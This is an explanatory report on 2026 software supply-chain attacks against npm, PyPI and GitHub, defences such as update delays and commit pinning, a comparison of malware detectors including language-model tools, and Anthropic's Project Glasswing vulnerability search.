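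OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware from the attack ran on two employees' devices and copied a limited number of credentials from the internal code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Someone with those certificates could make a fake ChatGPT app that a computer would accept as genuine, so OpenAI replaced them and told all Mac users to update its apps by 12 June. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or altered its software.

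After the axios attack in March, OpenAI had started to introduce a waiting period for new packages. The two devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was hit within about a minute. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), malicious code ran on its build machines at 19:21 UTC. The company replaced the credentials it thought the malware had taken but overlooked one. Three days later an attacker used it to copy all of the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. The security company Mandiant later reviewed the case and found no sign of tampering with the code Grafana delivers to users.

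GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) confirms that a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code compromised an employee's device. The attackers claimed to have copied about 3,800 internal repositories, and GitHub's investigation broadly supports that figure. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies the extension as Nx Console. Its makers traced their own break-in to a developer compromised in the TanStack attack, according to Windows Report's *GitHub Links Internal Repository Breach To TanStack Supply-Chain Attack*. GitHub's internal code was stolen within a week of the bad install on that developer's machine. As a precaution, GitHub replaced the key it uses to sign the version of its software that customers run on their own servers.

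None of these companies reports that malicious code ended up in a product it shipped. Apart from Mandiant's check at Grafana, those are the companies' own findings, and a company has reasons to play down such an incident. But in each case, the attackers wanted the secrets on developers' machines and build servers, and they got them before any product was ready to ship. Screening only the finished product would have been too late to prevent the theft.

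Cleaning up was also risky. On some machines, the TanStack malware checked every minute whether the GitHub token it had stolen still worked. If the victim cancelled the token, the malware deleted the user's files. Victims therefore had to disconnect the machine before cancelling the token.

### Blocking scripts, fixing versions and limiting credentials

Blocking install scripts would have stopped the SAP wave, which depended on them. It would also have stopped the original TanStack packages, whose install script was less obvious. Each package had an optional dependency hosted on GitHub instead of npm. The dependency ran a script during installation and then failed on purpose, so npm discarded it and left almost no trace.

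Version 12 of npm blocks such scripts by default and no longer fetches dependencies from GitHub or other outside addresses unless the developer allows it. GitHub had announced the restriction on Git dependencies in February because such dependencies could run code even when the developer had turned scripts off.

Blocking scripts does not stop code that runs later. People ran the malicious Trivy program themselves, and LiteLLM's stealer was inside the library. The infected version of guardrails-ai, a Python package from the May wave, ran its malware as soon as a program loaded it.

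Fixing dependency versions stops a project from installing new releases automatically. A lock file from before 11 May would have kept out TanStack's bad versions, as long as nobody updated it that evening. For GitHub Actions, a version tag isn't enough, because it can be moved to different code, as the Trivy case showed. Aqua Security advises users to refer to a step by its full commit hash, which is a permanent fingerprint of the exact code. Aqua also warns against relying on the "Immutable" badge that GitHub shows next to some releases, because it appeared next to the poisoned tags too.

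Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do later. Grafana's attacker used a stolen credential three days after the theft, by which time a one-hour credential would have expired. LiteLLM's leaders have started to replace their stored passwords with temporary ones for the same reason. But TanStack already used temporary credentials, and the malware used them immediately. Projects can also limit which steps have access to a credential. LiteLLM is now separating its tests, security scans and publishing so that a compromised scanner can no longer read the publishing password.

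GitHub, which owns npm, changed several other rules in 2026. Three of them, which GitHub lists among its measures against these attacks, bear directly on the cases above:

- Since May, a project can require a maintainer to approve each new version with a second factor before npm makes it public.
- Since June, workflows that strangers can trigger have had only limited ability to change a cache that other workflows use.
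- Since June, npm has blocked publishing for 72 hours when the owner of an important account changes its email address or uses a recovery code.

The approval step would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, because a maintainer would have seen 84 unexpected releases from workflows that had just failed. But the step is optional, and someone who maintains hundreds of packages may find it tedious. It would also be less effective in a case like AntV's, where the attackers controlled a maintainer's account, unless the attackers lacked the second authentication factor.

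### Waiting before an update

Many of these attacks would have failed if users had waited before installing new versions. Several package managers can now refuse any version younger than a chosen age, and Vanderlee and Carrera recommend an age of at least 24 hours. Dependabot's three-day wait doesn't cover a developer who types an install command by hand.

Suppose a company waits W days before installing a new release, and the registry removes a bad release after D days. If D is smaller than W, the company never installs the bad release. Otherwise, the company can be exposed for up to D − W days. The table applies a seven-day wait to the releases discussed so far.

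| Malicious release | Time until removal or warning | Avoided by a seven-day wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Nx Console extension | 18 minutes on one store, 36 on another | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | About 40 minutes | Yes |
| axios | Under 3 hours | Yes |
| TanStack, 84 versions | More than 2 hours | Yes |
| Trivy 0.69.4, the program | 3 hours 20 minutes | Yes |
| trivy-action, moved tags | About 12 hours | Not reliably |
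| Trivy images on Docker Hub | At most 3 days 7 hours | Yes |
| XZ 5.6.0 | 33 days | No |

An outside researcher reported TanStack's compromised packages about half an hour after the first ones appeared, but they remained available long afterward. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version if other packages depend on it, so TanStack's maintainers had to wait for npm's staff, which Linsley estimates added hours. The OSV vulnerability database could not help in the meantime because its entry, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), on which many composition analysis tools rely, appeared almost five hours after the attack.

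The figure for Docker Hub is an upper limit, taken from Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), which warns anyone who downloaded certain Trivy images between 19 and 23 March. The attackers added more images on 22 March, so possibly no single image was available for the whole period. But a company that waited only 24 hours before downloading new images might still have downloaded a compromised one that a three-day or seven-day wait would have avoided.

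The moved tags are an exception. A waiting period based on a version's apparent age would have accepted them, because their old version numbers and forged dates made them look years old. Pinning to a commit hash solves this problem. PyPI closed a similar gap in July 2026, when it began refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old. An attacker can no longer add a bad file to an older version that users already trust.

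A seven-day wait would have been too short to avoid the XZ backdoor. A company with that rule could have adopted version 5.6.0 on 2 March 2024 and run it for 26 days before Andres Freund reported the backdoor. It would have needed to wait almost five weeks, and it couldn't have known this in advance. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes another campaign for which seven days may have been too short. Its operators had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023, and people had downloaded them about 40,000 times.

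So waiting works well against noisy attacks on popular packages, where many people are looking, but badly against slow ones. Seven days seems sensible because it would have protected against every fast attack in the table except the moved tags. Waiting five weeks would delay every ordinary update by another month to guard against a rare case.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying an update is dangerous when it fixes a vulnerability. Suppose a company's dependencies receive one important security fix a month, and attackers learn to exploit each flaw two days after the fix appears. If the company waits seven days to install each fix, it is open to attack for five days a month, or 60 days a year. That could easily be worse than the risk the delay was meant to avoid.

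The usual answer is to exempt security fixes, as Dependabot does. An attacker could try to abuse this by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. That would not be enough with Dependabot, which acts on entries in GitHub's database of known vulnerabilities rather than the maintainer's description of a release. A company that lets its developers decide what is urgent has less protection. Someone should at least look at what changed before installing a fix that is a few hours old.

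After an attack, the waiting rule also blocks the clean replacement, because it is a new release too. This is usually harmless, because the company can stay on an older version. For most of the affected TanStack packages, the last good version dated from 15 March.

A more basic objection is that if everyone waits seven days, nobody will install the malicious version and notice the problem during that time, so the attack will succeed on the eighth day.

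The recent cases mostly count against this. Security companies download and examine new npm releases as they appear, so they can find malware without a victim reporting it. An outside researcher wrote up the TanStack malware, and the security company Socket phoned the maintainers soon afterwards to confirm it. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes an infected release from October that researchers detected after about 11 minutes. These researchers and security companies would have kept looking even if every other company had been waiting, and the wait would have given them more time.

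The objection is stronger for malware that their detectors fail to recognise. Freund came across the XZ backdoor on a pre-release version of Debian, and if nobody had run such versions, the backdoor might have reached stable systems. Attackers can also adapt to a known waiting period by writing code that does nothing for the first eight days. A test that only monitors a package's behaviour on its first day would miss that code, although static analysis could still find it in the file.

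Luck also played a part. Linsley notes that the TanStack attackers were easier to notice because they broke the project's tests and reused a published script, and that more careful attackers might have gone undetected for hours longer. A seven-day wait leaves ample room for such a delay, but a wait of a few hours wouldn't.

A company can also rely less on other people's installations by installing new versions on an isolated machine that holds no secrets during the waiting period and checking whether they try to contact unfamiliar addresses. Aqua took a similar precaution with its paid products, which use a separate copy of Trivy that lags behind the public one and goes through a security review. The malicious version never reached that copy.

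A waiting period also has to work everywhere a company installs packages. Older versions of some package managers silently ignore the setting, according to Vanderlee and Carrera, so a company may believe all its developers are protected when some are not.

### Attacks since the summer

The new defaults have not ended the attacks. In early August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop infected more than 400 npm packages with over two billion monthly installs, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gave a count three times as high, perhaps because the worm was still spreading.

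The release that researchers caught after 11 minutes in October was a toolkit for Tensorlake, a cloud service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. The isolation didn't protect developers who installed the toolkit, because they installed it on their own machines. The malware used an install script, although npm had begun blocking these by default three months earlier. The attackers were presumably counting on developers who used other tools or older versions of npm.

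Between 10 and 12 November, attackers targeted the repositories directly. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports findings by the security company Aikido. The attackers used 4,833 stolen GitHub accounts to put malicious code into 8,093 repositories. They altered an existing build workflow in 7,309 of them and added an install script in 771. The code looked for cloud credentials and for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face services.

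The attackers then removed their changes, in some projects after only about 50 seconds. A company that inspects such a repository today sees clean code, and has to search the history of changes and workflow runs to find out what happened. Some of the malicious code had already spread beyond GitHub by then, in one release of a PHP package and three releases of redock, a module for the Go programming language. A public server that stores copies of Go modules for faster downloads had also kept the malicious version of another module.

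## A test of eleven detectors of malicious npm packages

A company that waits before updating relies on outside researchers and security companies to find malicious releases, often with automated detectors.

The makers of a detector usually test it on packages they collected themselves, which makes published scores hard to compare. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 detectors, in 16 variants, on the same 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. Recall, the share of malicious packages that a tool caught, ranged from 44% to 99%. The tool that caught 99% also flagged about six of every seven harmless packages.

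### Collecting and labelling the packages

npm deletes malicious packages once it learns of them, so the researchers had to find copies. They took 5,004 package versions from five research collections. Security advisories gave them the names of others, and they recovered 4,547 of these from mirrors, servers that copy the registry and often keep what npm has deleted. They then removed 262 duplicates and 1,502 empty placeholders that npm had left where malware used to be.

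Three specialists in supply-chain security reviewed the remaining 7,787 versions and kept those that at least two judged malicious. They rejected 1,367, more than one in six, although an earlier collection or an advisory had listed each as malware. The review took about 287 hours of expert time, or roughly 45 seconds per specialist for each version.

They could work that fast because they looked only at the code that two of the tested tools, GuardDog and OSSGadget, had flagged. This may have favoured both tools. If neither tool flagged anything in a malicious package, the specialists had little to examine and could more easily have rejected it. Only 68 of the 6,420 packages in the final set had been missed by both.

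For the harmless set, the researchers took the latest versions of npm's most downloaded packages and checked that no database listed them as malware. Malicious code in such packages rarely stays hidden for long, so their harmless labels are probably reliable. But popular packages are unusually large and varied, which affects the false alarms.

### How the detectors work

The simplest tools look for suspicious words or functions. Microsoft's OSSGadget searches the text of a package for patterns such as curl and wget, two common download commands, and flags the package even when they appear only in the instructions for users. Packj's static mode flags any package that uses one of 56 JavaScript functions that reach files, the network or other sensitive parts of a computer.

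GuardDog, from the monitoring company Datadog, also traces data through the code. For example, one of its rules might track a stored password from where a program reads it and raise an alarm if the password ends up in a message to an outside server. GuardDog also has a list of legitimate install scripts from well-known packages, so that it can ignore them.

Packj's other mode, trace, uses dynamic analysis and runs the package in a sandbox.

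Machine-learning detectors turn each package into a set of measurements and learn from labelled examples which combinations suggest malware. The detector SAP, from researchers linked to the software company SAP, uses 140 measurements. Its SAP_DT variant feeds them into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions learned from the examples.

Two of the tools ask a language model whether a package is malicious. SocketAI uses the method from *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (2024), in which the model drafts a report on the package, criticises the draft and then revises it. IntelGuard retrieves examples of known malware that resemble the package's code and gives them to the model for comparison.

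The table gives precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall for five of the tools, with both modes of Packj shown. The false-alarm counts for GuardDog, SAP_DT and SocketAI follow from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| Detector | Method | Precision | Recall | False alarms on 7,288 harmless packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Rules and data-flow tracing | 96.99% | 89.92% | 179 |
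| Packj, static | List of sensitive functions | 50.41% | 98.69% | 6,234 |
| Packj, trace | Sandbox run | 56.82% | 95.47% | 4,656 |
| SAP_DT | Machine learning | 99.88% | 65.62% | 5 |
| SocketAI | Language model alone | 98.21% | 44.41% | 52 |
| IntelGuard | Language model with retrieved examples | 98.24% | 93.82% | 108 |

### The same functions for good and bad purposes

Guo and colleagues attribute most of these differences to the fact that harmful and harmless packages call the same functions. The function `child_process.exec`, for instance, runs a command on the computer. A legitimate package may use it to build its own files, and an attacker may use it to take control of the machine. A detector can tell from the function what the code can do, but has to infer the code's purpose from other evidence.

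Packj's static mode does little to infer a package's purpose, so it catches almost all the malware, but so many of its alarms are false that they are nearly useless. GENIE, another of the tested tools, is far stricter. It recognises the theft of system information only if at least three different pieces of that information flow into the same web request. Its precision was 99.76%, but it missed more than half of the malware.

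Combinations of actions are better evidence of purpose than single actions. Many harmless programs read the computer's name, but a program that reads the name, packs it into a message and sends it to an unknown server is much more suspicious. SAP_DT detected only 3.2% of packages that collected data without sending it, but 79.3% of those that also sent it.

More elaborate measurements don't necessarily improve detection. About 65% of SAP's 140 measurements only count files of different types. Two others, which count dangerous words and encoded text, were on average higher in harmless packages than in malicious ones. SAP_DT has high precision because it learned to recognize a very narrow range of malware from 102 samples, and it misses the rest.

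### Why two language-model tools scored so differently

SocketAI and IntelGuard both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher. The researchers attribute the difference to the evidence each tool gives the model.

IntelGuard's evidence comes from security companies' published reports. For *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026), Guo, Song and colleagues gathered 8,024 web pages and kept the 4,420 that explained actual malicious code. A language model extracted the code, what it did and why the analyst considered it malicious. One report concerned an npm package that posed as a library for Amazon's cloud storage. During installation, the package extracted text from an image, logo.jpg, and ran it as a program. The recorded reasoning is that a storage library may read an image but has no reason to execute it.

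To check a new package, IntelGuard goes through these steps:

1. It finds each call to a sensitive function and works backwards, collecting the lines that supply the call's data or decide whether it runs.
2. The model describes in words what this slice of code does.
3. IntelGuard compares the slice with every stored example, giving equal weight to similarity of the code and similarity of the descriptions.
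4. The model reads the closest examples along with the analysts' reasoning and decides whether the slice is malicious.

The detector flags a whole package if the model classifies even one slice as malicious. This rule is sensible, but it makes false alarms more likely in large packages. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless slice in 1,000, a harmless package with 20 independent slices would have about a 2% chance of a false alarm.

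SocketAI had several handicaps besides the lack of examples. Its instructions for the critique stage tell the model to challenge earlier suspicions, and the model often reversed correct findings as a result. The model also tended to give real malware scores below the alarm threshold, and the tool read at most 20 files per package. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so the commercial service may well perform better.

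Retrieval therefore probably explains less of the gap than the comparison suggests. In the IntelGuard paper's own npm test, a model that judged code directly, without retrieved examples, missed 44 of 1,028 malicious packages, while IntelGuard missed 24. That improvement is useful but much smaller than the 49-point gap. Retrieval made a much larger difference on disguised Python packages, where the direct approach missed 880 of 1,041 and IntelGuard missed 28.

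Giving the model less irrelevant code also seems to help. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MalTotal* on 50 malicious JavaScript projects. Among the projects short enough for the model to read whole, it missed 16.3%. When people cut each project down to the relevant lines, it missed 2%. The gain was smaller when software did the cutting, with recall rising from 86.9% to 88.9% on a larger JavaScript set.

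There is some reason for caution about IntelGuard's first place. Five of its eight authors also worked on the 11-tool comparison. IntelGuard's stored examples and the comparison's malware also both draw on packages listed in the OSV database, so IntelGuard may have stored write-ups of some test packages. The IntelGuard paper excluded such overlaps from its own tests and still found high recall, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the whole result.

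### Malware outside the JavaScript files

An npm package declares its install scripts in its manifest, package.json. In 1,362 of the malicious packages, or 21.2%, the install scripts contained the whole attack, so a tool that reads only JavaScript files would find no malicious code.

GuardDog, Packj and IntelGuard detected some of this malware, since each had a recall above 78.8%, the highest possible for a tool that missed all of it. Guo and colleagues therefore go too far in calling it structurally undetectable by code-analysis tools. GuardDog has a rule specifically for install scripts. A company choosing a scanner should check that it reads package.json as well as the code.

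Popular tools such as husky and prisma also run commands during installation, so reading an install script isn't enough to establish whether it is malicious. EMPHunter, which reads only install scripts, therefore groups similar scripts and ranks the unusual ones. In trials that mixed one malicious package with 111 harmless ones, it ranked the malicious package first 48.6% of the time and in the top ten 80.5% of the time.

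Altogether, 72% of the malicious packages abused install scripts. npm now blocks these scripts by default, which gives attackers a reason to put more of their code elsewhere.

A detector can't catch some attacks even if it reads every file in the package. MalTotal, for example, can't recognise a package whose own code is clean but which depends on a malicious one. The attackers who took over axios in March 2026 used this method. A company has to scan every transitive dependency separately to catch such an attack.

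Code that attacks visitors to a web page is also hard to detect, because the tools were designed for programs that run on servers and developers' machines. GuardDog caught 27% of packages that inject harmful content into web pages, and even IntelGuard caught only 62.5%.

### Learned detectors and newer malware

SAP_DT caught 87% of malware published in 2021 but only 39% of malware from 2023. ProfMal, a newer tool that learns from diagrams of a program's behaviour, fell from 90% to 66% over the same years. Cerebro, which uses a small language model trained on sequences of actions, fell from 77% on malware from 2022 to 27% on malware from 2024 and 2025.

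The attackers' code had become simpler rather than better hidden. The average malicious package made 12.5 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023. Many newer packages just run one short command that downloads the rest of the attack. The learned detectors had learned to treat scrambled text and long chains of actions as signs of malware, and a package with one ordinary-looking line has few of those signs.

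Most of the malicious packages (80.3%) used none of the eight evasion techniques the researchers looked for. More tools caught packages that combined four or more techniques than packages that used two or three, apparently because such heavily disguised code is itself unusual.

IntelGuard's recall stayed above 91% from 2021 onward, and Packj's static mode stayed above 97% throughout. GuardDog's recall dipped and then recovered to 91%. Guo and colleagues attribute the recovery to maintaining its rules, but they ran the same version on malware from every year, so updates during those years can't explain it. Attackers more likely returned to methods its rules already covered, especially abusing install scripts.

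Rules can also fit old malware too closely. In *Introducing GuardDog 3.0*, Datadog (2026) acknowledges that many of its earlier rules were too narrow and matched specific past examples. Version 3.0, released in June 2026, calculates a risk score by combining evidence of what a package can do with signs of malice, such as a suspicious web address. The comparison tested an earlier version, so its figures for GuardDog may not apply to the current one.

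### When two tools are better than one

A company can combine two detectors by acting when either flags a package or only when both do. The first option improves recall if the tools miss different packages, but it also combines their false alarms. Used this way, IntelGuard and a variant of MalPacDetector, which learns from 24 security-related features, caught 97.2% of the malware with a precision of 96.8%.

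Combining GuardDog with Packj's static mode worked poorly. GuardDog missed 647 malicious packages, so Packj could add at most 647 correct alarms, but it raised more than 6,000 false ones. Combining two SAP variants that use the same 140 measurements didn't help because they missed nearly the same packages.

Requiring both GuardDog and IntelGuard to flag a package reduces false alarms but misses more malicious packages. Together they reached a precision of 99.48%, which implies about 29 false alarms on the harmless set, but their recall was 86.3%. This arrangement also needs little computation, because GuardDog takes 2.6 seconds per package and the language model processes only the packages GuardDog flags.

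Datadog now uses a similar sequence. A cheap language model reads the changes in every new release and passes suspicious ones to an AI agent, which investigates further (Tafani-Dereeper and Doutre, 2026, *I will find you and I will flag you*).

### One hundred thousand uploads

Nearly half of the packages in the comparison were malicious, while almost none in a real registry are. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) reports that each week in 2022, PyPI's administrators removed about 20 malicious packages and developers published about 20,000 releases, or about one removal for every thousand releases.

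GuardDog wrongly flagged 179 of 7,288 harmless packages, or 2.46%. If developers uploaded 100,000 packages, 100 of them malicious, and GuardDog's detection and false-alarm rates held, it would catch about 90 of the malicious packages and raise about 2,460 false alarms (2.46% of 99,900). About 3.5% of its alarms (90 of some 2,550) would be correct, compared with 97% in the test.

| Detector | Malicious packages caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
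|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static | 99 | 85,450 | 0.1% |
| GuardDog | 90 | 2,460 | 3.5% |
| IntelGuard | 94 | 1,480 | 6% |
| GuardDog and IntelGuard, both | 86 | 400 | 18% |
| SAP_DT | 66 | 70 | 49% |

SAP_DT looks much better here than in the comparison, because having few false alarms matters more here than missing some malware. But its estimate is based on only five false alarms, and its recall on malware from 2023 was far below 66%.

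The harmless packages in the comparison were popular, which probably makes these estimates too pessimistic. Vu and colleagues ran three older Python scanners on popular and randomly chosen packages, and all three flagged more of the popular ones. PyPI's own checks of installation files flagged 33% of popular packages and 15% of random ones. If GuardDog's false positive rate were also half as high on ordinary uploads, about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

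The estimates could also be too optimistic. When Zhao and colleagues tested GuardDog on another JavaScript collection and counted any finding as an alarm, its precision was 75.9% and its recall was 84.3%. These figures imply that it flagged about 15% of the harmless packages. At that rate, it would raise about 15,000 false alarms in the example, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The PyPI administrators whom Vu and colleagues interviewed were willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at roughly a minute per alarm. For a scanner that checks packages after publication, they wanted a false positive rate of at most 0.001%, which would mean about one false alarm in the example. PyPI introduced its own malware checks in 2020, but the administrators stopped using them because they produced so many false alarms. Outside researchers scan packages instead and report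 what they find, partly for the publicity.

### Two trials of 37 days

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, tried a single detector in both a public registry and a company. They extended the SAP research tool with counts of 215 sensitive functions and signs of disguised code. The detector gives each package a score, and users set the score that triggers an alarm.

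The registry trial used 91,949 releases collected from PyPI between 31 March and 6 May 2025. Public databases and the trial's own review of the alarms identified 216 of them as malicious. The table shows how the results varied with the threshold, which is given as the highest false positive rate it allowed.

| Allowed false positive rate | Malicious releases caught, of 216 | False alarms | Precision |
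|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.8% |

At the 0.1% setting, which the researchers chose for PyPI, the detector raised fewer than five alarms a day and about half were correct, but it missed 124 of the 216 malicious releases. The researchers say this setting fits within the administrators' 20 minutes a week, but they count only the time spent on false alarms. Reviewing all 173 alarms at a minute each would average about 33 minutes a week.

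For the company trial, a large multinational software company supplied a list of 584 Python packages that it used in some of its products. These had 1,596 releases during the same 37 days. The researchers allowed a false positive rate of 10%, because the company had far fewer releases to check and more to lose from a missed attack. The detector raised 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day, which a security engineer could easily review.

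Nobody attacked any of the company's packages during the trial, so the detector's recall on them is unknown. The same setting caught about 90% of the known malware in the registry trial, but that figure may not apply to the company's packages. Many of the malicious packages on PyPI belonged to campaigns in which attackers uploaded several packages with nearly the same code. A company that already uses established packages is at greater risk from a hijacked release of one of them, as happened with LiteLLM.

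The trials still favour screening by companies. A company can use a sensitive detector because it checks only the releases it might install, while a registry has to check every release.

The detector also scored lower in live testing. When set to allow a false positive rate of 1%, it had a recall of about 69% in an earlier 80-day trial on PyPI, compared with 95% on a standard collection of malware. Retraining on packages from that trial helped, and recall at the same setting was 83% in the later trial.

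Other live trials measure precision but can't establish recall. *MalGuard* (2025) scanned 64,348 PyPI packages and confirmed 113 of 144 alarms. Most of the false alarms were users' test demos, and six were pranks. Zhao and colleagues ran MalTotal on about 120,000 GitHub repositories, chosen for suspicious signs in their popularity, and it flagged 1,553. They confirmed 564 as previously unknown malware and rejected 502 as false alarms. The remaining 487 were openly labeled as material for security testing or research.

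### Malware that nobody has found

Somebody had already found all the malware in these collections, so the measured recall covers only known malware. Write d for the share of all malware that people have discovered, r₁ for the tool's recall on that part and r₂ for its recall on the rest:

overall recall = d·r₁ + (1 − d)·r₂

If people had discovered 80% of all malware, and a tool caught 90% of that but only 30% of the rest, its overall recall would be 78%. The benchmark measures only recall on discovered malware. Nobody knows what share of all malware has been discovered, or what share of the undiscovered malware a tool would catch. That second share is probably lower than the benchmark recall, since malware that resembles earlier finds is easier to discover.

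The live trials have the same gap. If a malicious release raised no alarm and nobody reported it, Montaruli and colleagues would have counted it as harmless. The 216 malicious releases they counted are therefore a minimum, and the recall figures may be too high.

Tests on recent malware deal with part of the problem by showing whether a language model can recognise packages that it couldn't have read about during training. In the IntelGuard paper, Guo and colleagues report a recall of 98.75% on 959 malicious Python packages published after January 2025, later than the model's training data. That is good evidence that the tool doesn't just remember old cases, but the test still covers only malware that people had discovered.

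Attackers could also adapt if more companies and registries used these detectors. Montaruli and colleagues automatically rewrote known malware so that it did the same harm but looked different to their detector. Recall fell from 95% to 24%. After they trained the detector on rewritten examples, it caught 87% of new ones made with the same techniques. That is little evidence of how well it would catch malware rewritten with other techniques.

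The choice of harmless packages can also inflate a detector's score. In Vu and colleagues' Python collection, the average malicious package had 8 Python files and the average popular one had 115, so a detector can score well partly by telling small, hastily made packages from large, established ones. That won't help it catch a hijacked release of a popular package, which may contain thousands of ordinary lines and a few malicious ones. Comparing each release with the previous one, as Datadog's cheap language model does, is better suited to this case.

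GuardDog 3.0 gives the malicious LiteLLM release its highest risk score, 10 out of 10. But Datadog published GuardDog 3.0 three months after the attack, when its malware collection already included the LiteLLM release.

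## Project Glasswing and AI search of open-source code

AI models have become very good at finding accidental flaws in open-source software, which malware detectors don't look for. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because attackers could use it to find and exploit flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start.

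The partners included Amazon's cloud business AWS, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, according to the software developer Simon Willison. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In June it opened the programme to about 150 more participants (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

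Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Companies that use those projects benefit without taking part, if the maintainers fix the flaws Anthropic reports.

### From a suspected flaw to a fix

One of the flaws Anthropic found was in NSS, a library for encrypted connections. The code reserved memory for 22 extensions, optional items that two computers exchange when they open a connection, but there could be 23. When there were 23, the program wrote the last one outside the reserved memory. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of error to run their own code.

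Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and its public dashboard describe how such a search works:

1. The model maps the project, and several copies of it read different parts of the code.
2. A copy proposes a flaw, such as a limit that is one too low.
3. The model tests the proposal by trying to write an input that triggers the flaw. If the program crashes, the flaw is probably real.
4. One of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, judges how severe it is and writes a report.
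5. The maintainers receive the report privately and write a fix. Anthropic normally publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that is sooner.

Some maintainers have asked for every finding at once, and for them Anthropic skips the fourth step.

### Counting reports and fixes

Anthropic's (2026) dashboard counts findings at each stage. A post on an Openwall (2026) security mailing list preserves some of the figures from May.

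| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix rose from 6% to 12%. Up to 4,458 reported flaws were therefore still unfixed in November, although some of those reports were surely wrong. Composition analysis can't warn a company about most of them, because the details stay private until the disclosure period ends.

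By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate is a generous measure of precision because it counts flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The firms also review the most serious-looking findings first, so the rate may be lower for the rest. The model's severity ratings were less reliable. As of May, the reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of 1,752 suspected flaws that the model rated high or critical, but they agreed with that rating for only 1,094.

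Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. Many findings were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three November totals were lower than October's because the company had stopped counting duplicates.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the ledger's 7,349 entries. Only 217 entries were marked as fixed, compared with 629 on the dashboard. The ledger may simply lag behind, because Anthropic reveals a flaw's details there only when the disclosure period ends.

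In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. The ledger partly addresses the complaint about trust. It contains a hash of each finding, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed its account, but a hash can't show that a flaw is real. Dozens of findings are now public, including a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge certificates and impersonate a bank's website.

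Less detail is public about other AI searches in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 severe flaws in open-source libraries. IBM and Red Hat have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries through a programme called Lightwell. They haven't named the libraries or given severity ratings, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), so the figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's.

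### Better at exploiting, less clearly at finding

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June. It distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out an input that makes the program do what the attacker wants. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

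The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded severe vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its browser Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. But organisations were also spending far more on searching, partly with Anthropic's credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely.

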